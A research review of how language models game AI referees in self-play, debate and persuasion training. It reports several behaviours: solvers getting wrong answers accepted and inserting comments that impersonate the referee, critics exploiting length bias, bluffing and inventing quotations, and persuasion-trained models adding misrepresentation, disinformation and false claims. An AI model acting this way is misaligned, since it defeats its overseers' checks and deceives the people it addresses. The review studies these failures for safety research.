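Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the allowed divergence, M the number of preference comparisons and p the share of possible texts relevant to a given prompt. The predicted growth closely matched experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The limit set by the data rises very slowly with M. Increasing M from a thousand to a million roughly doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

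Self-play against a frozen reward model keeps increasing K while M stays the same. After some point, further rounds can raise only the referee's score. The formula fits reward models trained on preference pairs, like the one in Language Self-Play, better than it fits prompted judges, whose knowledge comes mostly from other training.

### Zhou's self-play experiment

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured exploitation in a self-play loop where the true answers were known. Qwen3 models answered grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then scored them itself without an answer key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were accepted. DPO then trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones on the same question.

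Zhou turned off the models' reasoning and asked for only a short structured answer. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to about 20%, leaving many wrong answers for the referee to accept. Zhou also compared the final answers with the key as an anchor, a fixed measure that the training never used. These were the results on 1,319 test questions after two rounds.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
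|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| All answers correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The first two rows are averages over three runs. Five rounds on a smaller set of questions also gave high acceptance and no clear change in accuracy.

The players' wrong answers became more likely to pass, even with a referee that had not changed. Because the model was judging itself, the referee might have become more lenient during training, so Zhou used the untrained model as a frozen referee on 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with the 4-billion-parameter player, from 0.44 to 0.93 with the 8-billion one, and from 0.60 to 0.89 with the 14-billion one. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Models from other families also accepted many of them, even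 when a panel had to agree unanimously.

A control run replaced the referee's verdict with the exact-match check but otherwise trained the same way. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run with the referee, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The referee's verdicts, not DPO itself, therefore caused the inflation in acceptance.

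Zhou also ran the loop with Gemma-3-12B. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no inflation, which suggests that whether a player finds the referee's errors depends partly on chance. The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer outputs, 40 to 44% of which hit the length limit, compared with 14% before. Length may have contributed to the inflation in these runs, but it can't explain the inflation in the Qwen runs, where answers were shorter.

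### The gap in numbers

The judge–truth gap is the share of outputs that the referee accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the accuracy, FP the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the referee rejects. The referee accepts a(1 − FN) correct outputs and (1 − a)FP wrong ones, as shares of the total. Subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a) × FP − a × FN.

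Before self-play, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of 0.036. This gives

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507,

the same as 0.716 − 0.209 from the table. After self-play, the false-positive rate of 0.906 and a false-negative rate of 0.035 give a gap of about 0.716. The average over three runs is slightly higher, at 0.735, because the rate of 0.906 comes from the run that Zhou calls the most conservative. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before any training. Self-play added about 0.23, and that increase is the part that counts as exploitation.

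Since FP can't exceed 1 and FN can't be negative, the identity also gives a ceiling:

gap ≤ 1 − a.

Zhou compares this ceiling, calculated from the starting accuracy, with the gaps after self-play.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.906 | 0.735 | 0.791 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.930 | 0.620 | 0.680 |
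| 4B, reasoning written out | 0.836 | 0.540 | 0.086 | 0.164 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | – | −0.041 | 0.107 |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The gap there is negative, so the referee wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. The third row comes from a single run with a variant of GSM8K. Its gap is small even though the referee accepted over half of the wrong answers, because there were few wrong answers to accept. When accuracy is high, the false-positive rate is therefore a better warning sign than the gap.

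Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but the basic version can't be falsified, because it only restates that a referee can't accept more than 100% of outputs. Using the starting accuracy as the ceiling makes a testable prediction, but that prediction assumes accuracy doesn't fall during training.

### With reasoning written out

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also used GSM8K but let the players write out their reasoning, trained them with GRPO, and used separate frozen referees that saw no answer key. The players were Qwen2.5 models: one with 0.5 billion parameters, which started at 33% accuracy, and one with 1.5 billion, which started at 61%.

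The share of answers the referee accepted rose in all 11 pairings of player and referee where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in the 12 pairings studied. With a 3-billion-parameter referee, for example, acceptance of the smaller player's answers rose from 57% to 91% while that player's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted answer followed the right steps but got the final addition wrong. Larger referees from the same family accepted wrong answers less often.

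When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger player gained 5.4 points, so the referee had caused its lack of progress. The smaller player showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers. We can therefore infer little about the referees under which its accuracy stayed flat, but referees could still have caused the drops in its accuracy under others.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy in Wang's results also exceeded the ceiling based on starting accuracy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter referee, the smaller player's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% while acceptance reached 100%, so the gap was 0.91, above the ceiling of 0.67.

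### From arithmetic to essays

Zhou's study is a preprint by a single author, and its largest effects come from arithmetic with accuracy deliberately lowered. Wang's experiments show that the lowered accuracy isn't essential. Zhou also found inflation in programming with normal reasoning, though programs, like sums, have a correct result. In that experiment, a model chose among its own programs instead of being trained. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share passing hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

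The finding can extend to essays only if there is a standard of quality apart from the referee's opinion. Without one, "wrong answer accepted" has no meaning. Careful readers could supply that standard, but they disagree with each other, so any estimate of the gap would be less certain than in arithmetic.

For players to learn to exploit the referee, overrated essays must also be easier to produce than good ones. This seems likely for some faults, since inventing a statistic takes less work than finding a relevant one. The feature the referee rewards must also not improve the essay. Neat presentation can't make a wrong sum right, but a confident tone may persuade readers, in which case the referee was partly right to reward it.

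Finally, players can exploit the referee only if there are enough poor essays to pass off as good. Zhou's gaps were small when most answers were already correct. The gap might also be small for a strong model writing routine essays, but essays have no answer key to measure its accuracy against, so we don't know how large the gap could be.

Experiments on open-ended tasks have found scores diverging as expected. Liu and colleagues, for example, saw this when they trained players against judges that scored without reasoning first. When judges of 1.7 billion parameters reasoned before scoring, the players' scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and then still fell, though by less.

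*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of such divergence. The referee may credit criteria that the text doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Stronger referees reduced the first problem but didn't eliminate it, and they couldn't fix the second. On medical tasks in *Checking the Checkers*, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak referee. A strong referee showed no such trend, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

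These experiments used other models to judge quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that this is enough to detect exploitation, because a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its scores by a constant and couldn't make them fall while the training referee's scores rise. But the effect of a bias for or against a style changes when players change their style. If the stronger judge marks down padding, as the 2026 judges do in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, its scores will fall as essays get longer, even if human readers find the longer essays just as good.

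## Does an opponent that argues back reduce exploitation?

In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, wrong sums could earn rewards because nobody showed the referee where the errors were. A second player could point them out. If this player earns more when the referee rejects the first player's answer, it should learn through training to find errors the referee misses.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through debate for tasks that people can't easily check. In this zero-sum game, two copies of a model see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. People can't judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most of them. After training,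 the debating model can answer without a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess that last point, but doesn't have to compare all the pros and cons of both places.

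The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Let H(q, x) be 1 if the referee accepts answer x to question q, and let H(q, x, y) be 1 if it accepts x after the opponent replies y. Without an opponent, a player needs only an x for which H(q, x) = 1, whether or not x is correct. With an opponent, it needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. An answer that exploits the referee can pass the first test, but it fails the second if some reply exposes the error in a way the referee can recognize.

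More turns can narrow a large dispute to one small enough for the referee to check. Suppose a player claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The player has to split the claim, say into 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The opponent picks the false half, the player splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which takes at most seven splits. The referee then only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too long for the referee to work through. They present the proof as an analogy, because real players aren't perfect and real referees aren't reliable algorithms.

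They also tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The referee was a small image classifier that recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the referee picked the right digit over the liar's 88.9% of the time. But the players searched for good moves instead of learning them, and they couldn't lie about the pixels. The honest player did slightly better when it moved second.

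### Debates about a hidden story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. The players could read the whole story, but the referee saw only the passages of it that they quoted. One player defended the correct answer, the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches. The referee was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen. Its confidence in each side served as the reward for training the players with a variant of DPO.

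Training raised the players' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the referee's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and nobody replies. Training made the consultants more convincing but did not make the referee more accurate. The table gives the referee's accuracy in each setting, averaged over the stages of training.

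| What the referee read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for both answers, scored separately | 72% |
| Consultants for both answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so replying to the opponent can explain only about two points of the nine-point difference between the first and last rows. The referee was also just as accurate when each debater gave a single speech with no chance to reply. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the case for both answers, and little from refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind.

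An opponent may still have discouraged exploitation during training. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while the consultants quoted fewer, though that drop was barely significant. The debaters' win rates under the training referee and under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned more tricks specific to their own referee.

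The players couldn't choose which answer to defend, so the experiment shows that the referee's verdicts improved but doesn't test whether players would give better answers. The referee was also handicapped by lacking a text, which the players could partly supply by quoting from it. Quotations can't make up as directly for a referee that reasons less well than the players.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

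Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate improves the answers themselves. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The referee was a separate, frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

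In each round, the solver writes a solution and the critic writes a short critique. The referee reads both and, without an answer key, gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r, the share of verdicts that judge the answer correct, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts judge it correct, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

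Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a one-player baseline, in which the same referee read the solution without a critique, and with a verifiable reward based on the answer key. The peak accuracies on held-out problems were 0.7263 for the baseline, 0.7474 for debate and 0.7730 for the verifiable reward. Debate therefore recovered

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

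of the gap that the model referee had left. The gain itself is only about two percentage points, and the 45% is fragile because the verifiable reward had a single run. If its true peak were at the lower bound that Kenton and colleagues report, 0.7585, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and counted several answers to one problem as independent, which they admit makes their statistics overconfident.

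The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments posing as the referee or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its outputs 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The referee's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the solver didn't learn to impersonate the referee or the critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

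Some of that stability may be because the debate solver received less training than the baseline solver over the same number of steps, which gave it less opportunity to find exploits. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The difference in training can't easily explain the higher peak, but it makes the comparison over time harder to interpret.

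### How well the referee told right from wrong

Kenton and colleagues tracked exploitation with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the referee's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the referee accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect referee scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The score falls when either player misleads the referee, as in this invented example with 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones.

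| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 5 | 0.76 |
| The solver exploits the referee | 69 | 25 | 0.29 |
| The critic exploits the referee | 35 | 1 | 0.45 |

The judge–truth gap in the first row is zero, because five errors in each direction cancel out. The MCC still counts all ten.

In the one-player baseline, the MCC fell steadily during training. Under debate, it remained stable for much longer, which is the most direct evidence that the critic reduced exploitation of the referee.

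Kenton and colleagues then weakened the referee by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its MCC became much less stable under debate too, but remained more stable than in the baseline. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal referee and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the extra turn did not help the normal referee, presumably because its judgment was already stable.

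The debates behind these figures were often poor. With the weakened referee, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and accused the critic in turn. The solutions still improved, and they are the part a developer would use after training.

The rewards also outweighed the instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak during training. With the weakened referee, this happened even when they also told the critic to mislead, although the referee's verdicts became less accurate.

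### The critic can exploit the referee too

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the referee's bias towards long text, and they think debate training with current models produces a critic that exploits the referee by default. A critic that always wins is also useless for training the solver, because every solution gets a reward close to zero and the update has no better solution to reinforce.

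Penalising critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words solved the problem. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held steady. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic's reward makes this kind of exploitation likely. If a is again the solver's accuracy, and FP and FN are now the referee's false-positive and false-negative rates instead of counts, the critic's average reward before penalties is

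(1 − a)(1 − FP) + a × FN.

A critic that never gets a correct answer rejected has FN = 0, so its reward is at most 1 − a, where a is the solver's accuracy. This limit is 0.25 when the solver is right 75% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time, so such a critic can earn less as the solver improves. Any reward above the limit must come from correct answers that the referee rejects.

Kenton and colleagues' default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A prompt that told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution led to the same behaviour.

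Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) that also used mathematics problems and a weaker referee. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were correct. The referee rejected more and more of the correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

Those two results are compatible because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the referee at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them six times as often as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. If the critic drove both rates to zero, the solver would learn nothing.

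The critic in that experiment also had the last word. In the longer version of the game, it learned to agree with the solution at first, let the solver reply, and then call the solution wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Giving the solver the last word would block this trick, but the solver could then make false claims that the critic couldn't correct. If both made their final statements at the same time, neither would have this advantage, but the critic would still get no reward for admitting that a solution is right.

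The main version of debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had the same two flaws, since the critic spoke last and received no reward for honesty. Something else must explain why their referee resisted exploitation, and they point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The critic had few wrong solutions to find, so it had little to gain from honest criticism.

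But Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to dominate on harder problems when its length was unlimited, so this failure doesn't require easy problems. Length limits seem at least as important. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of a 150-word critique. The referee's strength probably mattered too. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a stronger referee also came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly, and Kenton and colleagues' weakened referee was easily swayed by a critic that bluffed. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single random seed.

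### Does the critic have to learn?

In ordinary pairwise self-play, two solutions compete without commenting on each other. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The solver exploited the referee faster than in the one-player baseline, because the referee often chose on grounds other than correctness. A rival solution is evidently not a substitute for a critique that identifies the error.

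They also tried critics that didn't train along with the solver. The results were similar to the baseline or worse, so they concluded that the critic has to learn too. This is unsurprising because a frozen critic and a frozen referee together amount to a more elaborate frozen referee, and the solver has all of training to find solutions that both accept.

The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 with best-of-n sampling instead of training. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the players and a smaller open model as the referee, on 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, the players wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. With J(a, c) as the referee's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal solver chooses

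the a that maximises the minimum over c of J(a, c).

The researchers could strengthen either player by letting it choose from more samples. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the referee scored highest without a critique lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs.

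Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one barely changed the solver's accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques help mainly because averaging the referee's scores over them reduces noise. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each solution received only one critique, so a frozen critic there did not reduce noise in this way.

The two studies also apply different optimization pressure. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among solutions the model already writes, one problem at a time, so it can't discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such reuse is easy. When they trained on a fifth of the data, gains from the verifiable reward carried over to new problems much less well, while the one-player baseline declined less. This may be because a weakness in the referee is the same across all problems, whereas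 a mathematical skill helps with only some of them. A trained critic might therefore become useful only after the solver has found tricks that work against a frozen critic. Arcadia Alignment considers this possible, and its samples were too noisy to rule out a small benefit even in its own tests.

One of its examples shows a critique winning for the wrong reason. The problem asked how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. The solver had guessed a formula, which gives 6 for a tree with two arms of length one. One critique also calculated 6 for this case and failed to refute the formula, and the referee gave the solution a 59% chance of winning. Another critique calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the referee gave the solution zero chance.

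The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and the walk then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The referee was right to reject the formula, but it did so because of a counterexample that was also wrong. A critic also can't contribute much if it is no better than the referee at spotting errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better at this than the referee.

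### A debate game that did not train

A dishonest player can also hide an error in a part of the argument that is too hard for the opponent to refute. Prover–estimator debate, a theoretical design from 2025, is meant to prevent this. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a trusted checker can settle what remains. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate, a prover with false claims loses on average.

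Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play this game on the same kind of story questions that Arnesen and colleagues used. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the checker. The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always answers one half scores 0.25. They trained the prover with GRPO.

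Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's scores fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed, so it still played almost as it had before training. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the first 1-billion-parameter version.

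Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty at equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium. This warning applies to every debate design, since the theorem of Irving and colleagues also assumes perfect play. Guan and Hou also call the failure structural, although they list small models, shallow debates and a noisy checker among their limitations. Their prover barely changed during training, so their experiment can't show where a prover that learned would have ended up. Kenton and colleagues' much stronger model did learn in both roles, although in a simpler game.

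### From mathematics to arguments about values

Suppose two players disagree about whether a city should cap rents. If they dispute whether an earlier cap reduced the number of flats to let, the debate can narrow to a figure in a report, which the referee can check. If they agree on the figures but disagree about how much current tenants' security matters compared with newcomers' chances of finding a flat, more turns don't produce a smaller question that the referee can check. The verdict then depends on the referee's priorities, and players learn to appeal to them.

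Irving and colleagues expected this difficulty and warned that judges may reject any argument against what they already believe. They thought it reasonable to doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, even if it works for telling cats from dogs in photographs. They proposed choosing questions on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce the bias. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also asked whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when statements are hard to check.

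In a separate experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the referee to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution but had trouble convincing the referee. A referee of moral arguments might be just as hard to convince, and it would have no calculations to check.

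The failures in these experiments probably carry over to essays better than the successes do. Long critiques, bold type and invented quotations can sway a referee on any subject. In mathematics, the critic helped by pointing out skipped steps and unsupported claims. Essays contain these flaws too, but they are only part of what makes an essay good or bad.

Essays may suit debate better than problems with numerical answers in one respect. An essay's reasoning is part of what the referee judges, so a fault in it counts against the essay. Kenton and colleagues' referee had to judge only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is faulty. Even after a critic found a real fault, the referee might still have to solve the problem itself.

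But a critic can raise some objection to almost any essay about values, and no answer key separates the fair objections from the rest. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their steady rewards reflected good play because they checked accuracy separately. In a contest between essays, steady rewards could come from a critic that finds real faults or from one that has learned which complaints the referee accepts.

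## What happens in persuasion and writing, where no answer is correct?

An essay on rent caps can be free of mistakes and still not be good, because its quality also depends on how it affects readers and whether they like it, which varies from reader to reader. We therefore have to decide what a referee of essays should measure before we can ask whether it is accurate.

### Three targets for a referee

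A referee can represent what a given audience prefers, what experts value, or what is true and good for the audience. For example, a shop's description of a sports watch case might not mention the material. One sales pitch says that the case protects the watch, and another adds that it is soft, flexible silicone. Shoppers may well prefer the silicone pitch, while an experienced copywriter might find both dull. If the case is actually made of hard plastic, the silicone pitch misleads the shoppers who liked it. A referee trained on shoppers' choices would correctly predict their preference and so reward the pitch that invented the material.

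### Competing for a simulated audience

The silicone pitch closely resembles one that a model wrote after training in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. gpt-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In a method called text feedback, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. The referee was frozen, and each model trained once on 1,024 items, so this was a single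 round of self-play.

GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material. These are the results for text feedback on new items.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
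| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% with Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% with Llama.

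The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. In sales, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about nine in 1,024 to 13. Each figure averages three runs of GPT-4o's check, but rerunning the check doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods.

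El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a biography. The players again won more approval, and their misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Which harmful habits players learn therefore seems to depend on details of the referee.

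### Does a simulated audience predict a real one?

El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's text over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. If the goal is to write what shoppers prefer, this is a real gain, and the harm is in what the pitches tell them. But the check covered only one model and one task, after a single round of training. More rounds would give the players more chances to find messages that appeal to gpt-4o-mini but not to people.

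Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested simulated audiences more directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their position on three topics, read Reddit comments about each one, and rate it again. Six models then predicted each person's final position. When given the person's starting position, five of the six showed no consistent bias towards either side, although their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The predictions failed when the models had to invent the starting position themselves.

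The models also changed position more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, but the models' rankings varied much less. The failure to match people's rankings matters most for self-play, because training depends on how a referee ranks competing texts. A simulated audience could predict the average opinion after a discussion and still reward arguments that people find less convincing.

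Some trained persuaders succeed with audiences they haven't trained on. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model that learned to persuade a larger one also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models. This makes it less likely that the small model had only learned tricks that work on one referee, but the new audiences were also language models and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

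*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward even more closely to a simulated listener. The reward after each turn of a conversation comes from the probabilities that a frozen model assigns to answers about its own beliefs. The player gets more frequent feedback, but that feedback is only as realistic as the simulated listener.

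### What persuades real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters.

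The advantage seems to come from how much the systems write. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and typing speeds, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a larger share of the claims was false. The correlation between that share and their sense that the other side had lied was just 0.05.

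A referee that favours longer answers in arithmetic is wrong, but one that rewards making a large number of claims in a persuasion task may be correctly predicting what will persuade its audience. Players trained against it could become more persuasive and less truthful without exploiting any error in its predictions.

Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But most of the effect on opinions didn't last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A referee trained on ratings taken right after a conversation would therefore mostly reward short-lived changes.

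None of these AI systems had trained by self-play against the participants. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), came closer by training a referee on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. A model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the referee chose one. This increased the effect on new participants by 2.3 points for two open Llama models, but by only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

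The referee's choices therefore worked on people outside its training data. But across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiment also used best-of-n sampling instead of training, so it couldn't show what happens when a player learns from such a referee over many rounds.

### How well referees judge stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests referees for fiction against votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories from shared prompts. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with clearly more votes as better. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs, and small reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Training a referee to reason before judging lowered its agreement to 72%, although such reasoning often helps in mathematics.

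Self-play needs a referee that can rank a model's own stories, and agreement with human readers was much weaker on that task. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and their trained referee picked the best and worst in each set. Online workers preferred the story the referee ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Agreement would probably be even lower for two stories from the middle of the ranking, which are harder to tell apart.

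Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among readers. If a share p of readers prefers one story, no referee can agree with a randomly chosen reader more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. With a 60–40 split, even a perfect referee would agree only 60% of the time. The votes also come from Reddit users, who are reported to be more often male and educated than the general population.

Expert readers can prefer different writing from lay readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes compete with three models at imitating acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges preferred the models' text. A referee that always chose the model's text would have agreed with the experts 17.3% of the time, but with the lay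 judges more often than not.

After the models trained on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the models' writing 62% of the time. That improvement came from imitating human books, without a referee. Referees that learn from professionals' edits may also help. One in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reached 74% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, but the paper concludes that the improved text was still far from expert quality.

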